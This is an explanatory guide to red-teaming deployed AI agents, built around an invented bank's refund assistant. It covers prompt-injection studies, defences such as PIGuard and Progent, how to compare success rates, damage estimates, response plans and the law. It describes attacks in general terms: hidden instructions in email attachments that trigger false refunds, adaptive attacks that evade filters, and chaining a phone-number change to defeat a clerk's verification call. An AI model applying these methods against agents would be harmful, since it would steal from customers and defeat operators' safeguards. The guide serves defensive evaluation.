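PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, so a report based on those alone would have made it look perfect. The adaptive attacker sometimes got past it, but less often than the 52.4% of the time it succeeded against an agent with no defence. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions held up well against both fixed and adaptive attacks. However, the adaptive attacker had only six rounds, and an attacker who kept trying might do better.

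A low success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. On an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have seemed to work. A reviewer should ask for the success rate with the defence switched off.

Ma and colleagues found that the adaptive attack got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time when users told the agent exactly what to do. The rate was 54.2% when the task was vague and the agent had to find out what to do, for example when users asked it to do everything on a to-do list. This is a particular concern for the example bank, because its assistant always learns what to do from the customer's email.

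Other tests have found larger gaps. In the US government's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the best new one in 81%, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The testers developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so they had not tailored an attack to each task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, though the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

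A borrowed list of attacks is especially weak evidence if it comes from tests of an easier target. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The bank's testers did well to resend the old emails after adding the filter and then write new ones to get past it. They also ran several hundred ordinary emails through the filter but left the result out of the report, so the board member can't find out how it treats honest customers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this omission as common and gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a false-alarm rate of 40%. In the AutoDojo tests, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary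 tasks with PIGuard or ProtectAI in place.

### Whether another team could repeat the work

Tests of a defence are more convincing when someone with no interest in its success repeats them. The developers of Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a set of rules, reported that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a different model, and the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack designed to get past Progent, which succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point, because the model was weak and they tried only one adaptive attack, but it is better evidence than the developers' results alone.

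The example bank can't publish its emails for others to try, but it can ask a tester who wasn't involved to repeat one finding from the records. If the attachment email again works about seven times in ten, the records are good. The repeat wouldn't show whether the first team had looked in the right places. To learn that, the bank would have to give a second team the scope statement but not the results.

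The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from a similar overlap between two catches. Suppose the first team found three weaknesses and the second found four, including two that the first had found. The estimate is 3 × 4 ÷ 2, or six weaknesses, of which the teams have found five. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

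### When two success rates can be compared

In their report, the bank's managers compare a success rate of 3% before the filter with one of 2% after it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for such a comparison: both figures must measure the same thing, and both tests must measure it accurately.

Published comparisons often fail the first condition because one attacker had more tries. In one study, a new attack on a chatbot had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an older method. But the researchers generated 392 replies to each harmful request with the new method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the old method. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

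Chouldechova and colleagues then showed how much an attacker can achieve by repetition alone. They sent a chatbot each of 160 requests 50 times, using no attack method, and set it to vary its replies widely. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same chatbot, though with a different grader.

The goals have to match too. The same earlier study reported success rates above 80% for getting two chatbots to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten test requests in that category and thought that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case.

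The second condition is harder to check, because a grader may make more mistakes of one kind on one system than on another. Suppose attackers actually succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first, the grader detects 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both systems, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The reviewer needs the rates of both kinds of mistake, measured separately for each system.

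*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several defences against fixed and adaptive attacks. For one model, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed figure came from 420 cases and the adaptive one from 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Some of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

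The bank's 3% and 2% don't meet the first condition, because they come from different emails. The board member finds a better comparison in the records. The three successful emails worked in 12 of 30 tries without the filter and in none of 30 with it. The goal, the number of tries and the grading were the same, so the filter clearly helps against those three emails.

She would need to be even more careful when comparing her bank with another. A bank with identical results might report a rate of 7.5% because its testers counted the three emails out of 40 that worked at least once. An average can also combine very different harms. In one set of tests at CAISI, the attacks' goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. Two systems could have the same average even if one usually sends the email and the other usually gives up the files.

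To compare next year's exercise with this year's, the bank should keep the same goals, tries per email, grader and instructions to testers, since all of these can affect the attacks' success rate. The testers should resend this year's emails and spend as many hours writing new ones as they did this year. They should report the results for old and new emails separately, because an assistant can improve on old attacks while getting no better at resisting new ones.

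### Red teaming as show

In their 2024 paper, Feffer and colleagues also complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying which harms testers should look for, who should take part or how anyone should manage the risks they found. Companies didn't agree on these questions either. The organisers of only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Feffer and colleagues accepted that companies might be using red teaming well in private, but thought that offering it as the answer to every worry about AI came close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them.

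In July 2025, Majumdar and colleagues argued that red teams should question the whole project, from the first idea to the system's retirement. They want teams to ask whether the job needs AI at all and whether users might come to rely on it too much. They call an exercise "performative" unless someone tracks the problems it finds and checks that the fixes work without causing new ones.

Few operators could examine all of that, and the example bank certainly can't in 60 person-days. A narrow exercise is still useful if the operator makes an equally narrow claim about it. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some red teams only want to show that a failure is possible, which doesn't require a success rate. One false refund in a test account proves that an email can make the assistant pay out wrongly, however small the exercise was, but an operator needs far more evidence to claim that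 nobody can do it.

The board member finds a sentence in the draft annual report saying that independent experts have red-teamed the bank's AI. This is true, but most customers would take it to mean that the AI is safe. She suggests saying instead that two hired testers and two of the bank's staff tried to obtain false refunds by email, succeeded, and got past the bank's first fix with one of ten new emails, but the press officer decides to leave the subject out of the report.

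An exercise can still be too narrow even if its report claims no more than the tests showed. An operator could choose a small scope to avoid bad news and then describe it honestly. If the bank had tested only the supplier's model, a truthful report would not have helped the board decide whether to let the assistant pay refunds. A reviewer should also ask whether the testers examined the part of the system that the decision depends on.

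### Whether the advisers made a difference

The board member is equally sceptical about the consultation. A list of distinguished advisers shows who attended, but the bank may have ignored their advice. She asks the head of fraud to name, for each adviser, a scenario, number or decision that the adviser changed.

| Adviser | What the bank changed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | The testers tried attachments and senders' names | 11 of the 12 false refunds from the copy |
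| Detective | The bank limited its estimate to 60 refunds a campaign | The estimated loss fell from $120,000 to $48,000 a year |
| Debt adviser | The bank counted customers who would borrow while refunds stopped | 17 people, whom it had overlooked |
| Analyst | The bank learned that about twenty banks share its supplier | Nothing yet |

Without the computer scientist, the testers might have obtained one false refund in 400 attempts and told the board that the assistant was nearly safe. Nothing has come of the analyst's advice because nobody at the bank has decided how to warn the others. The bank is at fault for this, and the board member asks for someone to take charge of it.

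Advisers can be useful without changing anything. If the detective had agreed with all the managers' guesses, the managers could have relied on those guesses more, provided he had a real chance to disagree. The meeting dates help show whether advisers had that chance, since an adviser who first saw the plan after testing had finished came too late to affect the testing. If managers write down their own estimates before they meet the advisers, they can later see what the meetings added.

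She also looks for disagreements. If people from four professions seem to agree about everything, they probably discussed only easy questions, or nobody wrote down the arguments. The bank recorded that the detective and the computer scientist disagreed about whether a gang would spend $5,000. But the main text gives only the average estimate of two campaigns a year, and the computer scientist's view that there could be seven is in an appendix.

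Then she phones the advisers to ask what they have seen. The computer scientist has read the full results. The debt adviser is annoyed because the two-page summary she received described her 17 people in debt as "some customer inconvenience". The bank has good reason not to send everyone its attack emails, but it can send each adviser the passages that rely on their advice and ask whether they agree.

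### Checking the damage estimate later

No one, including the board member, can tell yet whether $48,000 a year is right. The bank could compare the estimate with what happens, but a single year would show little. If the bank correctly expects two campaigns a year and they arrive independently, the chance of a year with none is about 14%. If the true average is one every two years, the chance is about 61%. A year with none would therefore suggest that the estimate was too high, but wouldn't settle the question. For three years with none, the two chances would be about 0.25% and 22%, so the bank could then lower its estimate with some confidence. It would need longer if campaigns come in waves.

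For rarer events, the wait is too long to be useful. By the rule of three, an operator would need about 60 years without an incident to be reasonably sure that the true rate was below one in 20 years. By then, its supplier would have replaced the model many times. Sixty banks could together collect 60 years of records in one year, but if they shared a supplier, their records would provide less evidence than 60 independent ones.

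The bank can learn faster by checking the parts of its estimate separately. It assumed that a gang would send 5,000 emails in two weeks. The assistant normally receives about 4,000 in that time, so such a campaign would be obvious in the logs even if every attack failed. If the logs show no surge, gangs may not have attacked, or they may have sent fewer and better emails.

Near misses can help show whether the exercise was any good. These are attacks that failed or that somebody stopped in time, such as an email that the filter caught or a payment that another bank blocked. They should be more common than successful thefts, and the text of a blocked email shows how skilled the attackers are. But an increase in near misses could mean either more attacks or better detection. Staff may also hide their own near misses if they expect managers to blame them.

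Thefts that nobody notices are a bigger problem. The bank can look for them by rechecking a random sample of refunds. Suppose the assistant pays about 20,000 refunds a year. The estimated loss of $48,000 would then amount to 120 false refunds, or 0.6% of the total. If staff recheck 300 refunds and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of all refunds could still be false, or 200 refunds worth $80,000. Staff would need to recheck about 500 and find nothing wrong before they could say losses were probably below the estimate.

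The filter makes the comparison harder still, because the $48,000 estimate is for the assistant without it. If losses stay low, the bank won't know whether the estimate was too high or the filter worked. The board member asks the managers for a separate forecast for the assistant with the filter, with ranges for the number of campaigns, the emails in each and the refunds paid. The head of fraud has to bring that forecast back to the board in a year, along with the logs.

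## Deciding what to change, and whether to keep using the system

The example bank's board now has a report it can mostly trust and an assistant whose refund limit is still $50. The board has to decide whether to raise the limit to $500 again, add more safeguards or stop the assistant from paying refunds altogether.

### Weighing the five answers

Comiter's suitability test has no formula for turning the answers to its five questions into a decision on how much AI to use, if any. In his Belfer Center report, he gives particular weight to the consequences of an attack and the available alternatives, so a system that is easy to attack can still be suitable if an attack would do little harm or if nothing else could do the job. As an example of extreme caution, he cites part of the US nuclear command system, which still ran on 1970s technology when he was writing because the weaknesses of newer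 computers were too great a risk.

The bank can express most of its answers in dollars a year. The ease of an attack and the damage it would do together give the expected theft. The bank counts value and opportunity cost only once, as the extra cost of doing the assistant's work another way. The bank and its figures are invented.

| How the bank handles refunds | Extra cost a year | Theft a year, with the detective's limit | Theft a year, without it |
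|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays up to $500 alone | $0 | $48,000 | $120,000 |
| A clerk approves anything above $100 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| A web form with fixed rules replaces it | $110,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Clerks answer every email | $260,000 | $0 | $0 |

The detective estimates that a gang could cash out only about 60 refunds before it ran out of accounts. If he is right, leaving the assistant unchanged is the cheapest choice, at $48,000. If he is wrong, it would cost $120,000, more than even the web form.

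### Whether human approval pays for itself

About 10,000 refunds a year are above $100. A clerk who spent 12 minutes on each, at $30 an hour, would cost the bank $60,000. Suppose thieves respond by asking for $100 a time and change nothing else. Under the detective's limit, the yearly loss falls from $48,000 to $12,000, a saving of $36,000, which is less than the clerk costs. Without the limit, the loss falls from $120,000 to $30,000, and the saving of $90,000 more than covers the clerk. The bank can't tell from its own tests whether the limit applies, so its decision depends on information from the police.

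The managers can work out how far off the detective's estimate of 60 refunds per campaign would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. They expect two campaigns a year, and the rule saves $300 on each refund, so a gang would have to cash out more than 100 refunds per campaign. With 20 mule accounts, each account would have to last for five payments instead of three. The managers can ask the detective whether he has seen accounts last that long, which is easier to answer than whether 60 is right.

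Thieves might respond to the rule by requesting more refunds as well as smaller ones. Under the detective's limit, this would not change the decision, because even a rule that stopped every theft would save only $48,000. Without the limit, if thieves doubled the number of refunds, they would take $60,000 a year and the rule would only just cover its cost. The new filter could also change the decision, since these losses are for the assistant without it. If the filter halved the $120,000 loss, the rule would save $45,000 and would no longer be worth having.

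In the bank's small simulation of possible losses, the rule saves $42,000 in an average year and saves more than it costs in about one year in four. A bank can absorb the bad years, but a small charity that would have to close after losing $240,000 might reasonably pay for the rule anyway, as people pay for insurance.

The detective's knowledge of gangs also suggests a cheaper rule. A gang has to get the money into an account it controls, so a clerk could check only refunds to newly entered accounts. About 1,000 honest refunds a year go to such accounts. Phoning each of those customers on the number in the bank's records, at half an hour a time, would cost $15,000. If clerks still let through one in ten of a gang's 150 false refunds, the gang would get 15 refunds per campaign, or $12,000 in a year with two campaigns. The total cost would be $27,000 with or without the detective's limit, so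 the bank would no longer need to know whether he is right. A clerk who normally makes about 20 such calls a week would also notice 75 more.

The board chooses this rule, keeps the filter and restores the $500 limit. A dishonest customer could still trick the assistant into paying a refund into their own account, but the bank would at least know who they were.

### Harm that outweighs the savings

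The worst case in the bank's report is that a stranger persuades the assistant to reveal the address of a customer hiding from a violent partner. The board deals with this separately from the theft. The assistant doesn't need addresses to pay refunds, so the engineer removes them from its customer look-up. The change costs almost nothing, and the board doesn't have to estimate how likely such a leak was.

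The decision would be much harder if the assistant could not work without addresses. The bank would keep the savings while the customer bore a danger they had not agreed to, and a cost-benefit total would not show this. The board could reasonably decide to give up the assistant even though replacing it with clerks would cost $260,000 a year.

Concern for customers can also be a reason to keep a system running. The debt adviser estimates that 17 people would have to borrow if the bank's refunds stopped for three days, so the bank should arrange another way to pay refunds before it switches the system off.

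A gap in the testing can matter as much as a bad result. The testers never played the malicious employee, so the bank has no estimate of what such an employee could steal. The board restricts access to the refund log and the assistant's written instructions to the few staff who need them, and asks for a test of the malicious employee's role within six months.

### When managers resist the findings

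All this assumes that managers want to act on what the testers found. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testing. Several described managers who did not want to act on the findings.

Eleven said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then, a serious finding could require expensive rework. On the fifth day of one test, a tester's boss hinted that his team should let the defenders win. Another team broke into a weather-forecasting system and found that it could pause the sensors. Managers at first liked the fake weather disasters the team generated, thinking they might attract attention on social media, but later angrily ordered the testers to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

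Some employers aimed to do only enough to avoid trouble with regulators. A tester at an e-commerce company said the company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least". Testers also had little power. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

The study is small, and Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants. Most of those interviewed worked for universities or organisations that build AI, so the interviews don't show how often operators behave like this. But operators have similar reasons to resist bad news. They may have signed a long contract and moved clerks to other jobs, and the manager who chose the system may fear looking foolish.

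Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development. An operator could do something similar by testing a product before it signs the contract, when it can still decide not to buy. It can also decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. The example bank's rules of engagement required a quick repair if testers found a weakness that a thief could use that day, so the bank lowered the refund limit without the testers having to argue for it. The board makes the final decision itself because the head of operations chose the assistant.

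### Response plans

Comiter advises operators to write response plans for the attacks they consider most likely, based on what their enemies already try. He wants them to act as soon as they see someone preparing an attack. For example, a person who sends a content filter the same image a hundred times may be an attacker looking for a version that gets through, or a developer running tests. At the example bank, the equivalent would be a run of nearly identical emails from different addresses.

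Some plans need the police. When a traffic light breaks, drivers can usually cope until an officer arrives. But if someone alters a stop sign so that a driverless car can't recognise it, the car may drive through before its passengers can intervene. Comiter therefore wants police to send officers to altered signs immediately. The officers would need training to understand that what looks like harmless graffiti may be an attack, and police might need agreements to share information with the companies that control the cars' software. Those agreements could matter more than how fast police respond, because an officer might take ten minutes to reach the junction, while a company that knew about the sign could perhaps warn all its cars within seconds.

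An operator should not give the police a job in its plan unless they have agreed to do it. The example bank had assumed that the detective's squad would freeze stolen money. The detective says that nobody in his squad works on Saturday nights, and that the bank should phone the receiving banks' fraud desks itself. The bank rewrites its plan:

1. Helpline staff call the head of fraud as soon as a customer reports a refund they never requested.
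2. The head of fraud or the head of operations stops the assistant paying refunds but leaves it answering questions.
3. The fraud team phones the receiving banks within the hour.
4. The engineer saves the emails, attachments and payment records.
5. Two clerks pay urgent refunds by hand, starting with customers who would otherwise have to borrow.
6. The head of security warns the supplier and other banks the same day, and reports the theft to the detective's squad.

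### Telling the supplier and other banks

The bank should tell its supplier what the testers found without waiting for a theft. The supplier needs the exact emails and attachments, the model version and how many tries worked, but no customer data. The bank should also ask whether the supplier can reduce the problem, by when, and whether it will warn its other customers.

Giving the supplier time to repair the flaw before telling anyone else, as security researchers often do, makes less sense here because prompt injection has no complete fix and about twenty banks may be using the same model. To protect themselves, those banks only need to know that hidden instructions in an attachment can trigger a payment, and that checking new accounts by phone helps. The head of security sends that warning through the industry's information-sharing centre and gives the wording of the attack email only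 to the supplier. The bank's lawyer first checks whether the supplier's contract allows this and whether the US law that protects some information sharing would apply. The computer scientist plans to publish her paper 90 days after the final report, so the other banks have until then to prepare.

Different people inside the bank need different parts of the report. The board sees every finding and the reasoning behind the damage estimate, but not the attack emails. The engineers see the emails too. Helpline staff and clerks get one page on what to look out for and whom to call.

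Comiter points out that people who want to check that an AI system is fair often need access to its data and methods, and that the same access would help an attacker. He suggests letting a trusted third party audit the system instead of publishing everything. The example bank could let an auditor read the attack emails at its office but not take copies.

### When to test again

There is no agreed interval between tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo on AI in the US Department of Defense, recommends that the department study how often to re-evaluate systems in use. One reason to repeat tests is drift, a decline in a model's performance over time.

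An annual test is a sensible minimum, but an assistant can become unsafe the day after one, so the bank also lists changes that should lead to a new test.

| What changes | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Resends all 50 old attack emails and spends two days writing new ones |
| The assistant gets a new tool | Tests that tool fully before customers can use it |
| Police or researchers report a new kind of attack | Tries it on the copy |
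| Refunds start going to an unfamiliar card company | Reviews the damage estimate with the detective |
| New staff take over the helpline | Repeats the Saturday test call |

A new tool can undo a safeguard that worked before. Suppose the bank lets the assistant update customers' phone numbers. A thief could first have it enter a new number, then ask for a refund to a new account. The clerk would phone the thief, who would confirm the request. A test that only tried to get a refund without approval might miss this.

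### What the law requires of operators

The EU's AI Act distinguishes operators, which it calls deployers, from providers, which develop a system or put it on the market. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Providers must manage the risks of these systems and make them resistant to attacks, including data poisoning and manipulated inputs. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

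The operator's own duties are lighter. *Article 26*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the Act, requires operators to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules for financial firms. Article 26 does not require operators to attack their own systems, but an operator that does so may discover a risk it must then report.

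These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The stand-alone group includes credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), but the example bank's refund assistant probably falls outside it.

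Some lighter duties already apply more widely. Operators have had a duty concerning their staff's understanding of AI since 2 February 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The July regulation softened this duty, so operators must support that understanding but need not guarantee it. Most of the Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to White & Case. An adviser who helps operators prepare for the Act writes in the IAPP article that operators often wrongly think their duties are the vendor's job.

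Much of the US law aimed at AI operators comes from the states. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required operators to assess and manage risks. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a narrower replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though the law firm warned in May that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

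The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans or insurance. Developers must describe a tool's known limitations and risks, and tell operators about material updates, which would be a cue to test again. Operators must tell people that they use the tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The new law drops the requirement to assess risks. The example bank's lawyer would have to check whether refusing a refund counts as a decision about a financial service.

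Britain has no general AI law that divides duties between developers and operators. The example bank would mainly have to follow financial regulation and the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law. The UK GDPR gives most responsibility to the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which is usually the operator. The operator and any supplier that handles the data on its behalf must both protect the data in proportion to the risk, which can include regularly testing their security. If a breach puts people at risk, the operator normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator.

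### Whether a documented test reduces liability

Comiter accepted that no operator could protect an AI system completely, so he wanted regulators to require reasonable efforts, and perhaps to be more lenient with operators that had made an honest attempt at the suitability test.

Texas has a law that comes close to this. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a court may not hold a company liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, including red-team testing. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the state code published by the Texas Legislature. Without that protection, a company could have to pay up to $200,000 for a violation that it can't put right.

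But the protection covers only violations of that chapter, which private citizens cannot sue under. The chapter mostly bans harm that a company intends, such as using AI to encourage crime or to discriminate unlawfully, and a company usually knows what it intends without red teaming. The protection would not recover the money stolen from the example bank, or help the bank if customers sued under another law.

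British data protection law is less explicit but may be more useful to an operator. When the regulator decides whether to fine a company and how much, it must consider the security measures the company had taken. A record of thorough testing and prompt repairs could therefore reduce a fine, though the regulator also considers other factors, such as how many people the breach harmed.

A record of testing can also count against an operator. Colorado's attorney general will normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, he can refuse if the company knew it was breaking the law. A red-team report that managers had read and ignored might help him prove that they knew. In an ordinary negligence case, a customer's lawyer could use such a report in the same way.

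This is a reason to act on the findings, and a poor excuse for not testing, since an operator that never tested may also seem careless. It also suggests a weakness in Comiter's proposal. If regulators were lenient towards any company that had run a test, a company that wanted to do just enough to avoid being the least compliant would buy the cheapest test that counted, so regulators would have to look at what the company did with the results.

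The example bank's minutes therefore record what the board decided about each finding, who will make the change and by when. If the board decided to do nothing, the minutes give the reason. A customer's lawyer who reads them two years later can see that the board knew gangs might still steal about $12,000 a year, and why it chose not to spend another $60,000 a year on approving every refund above $100.
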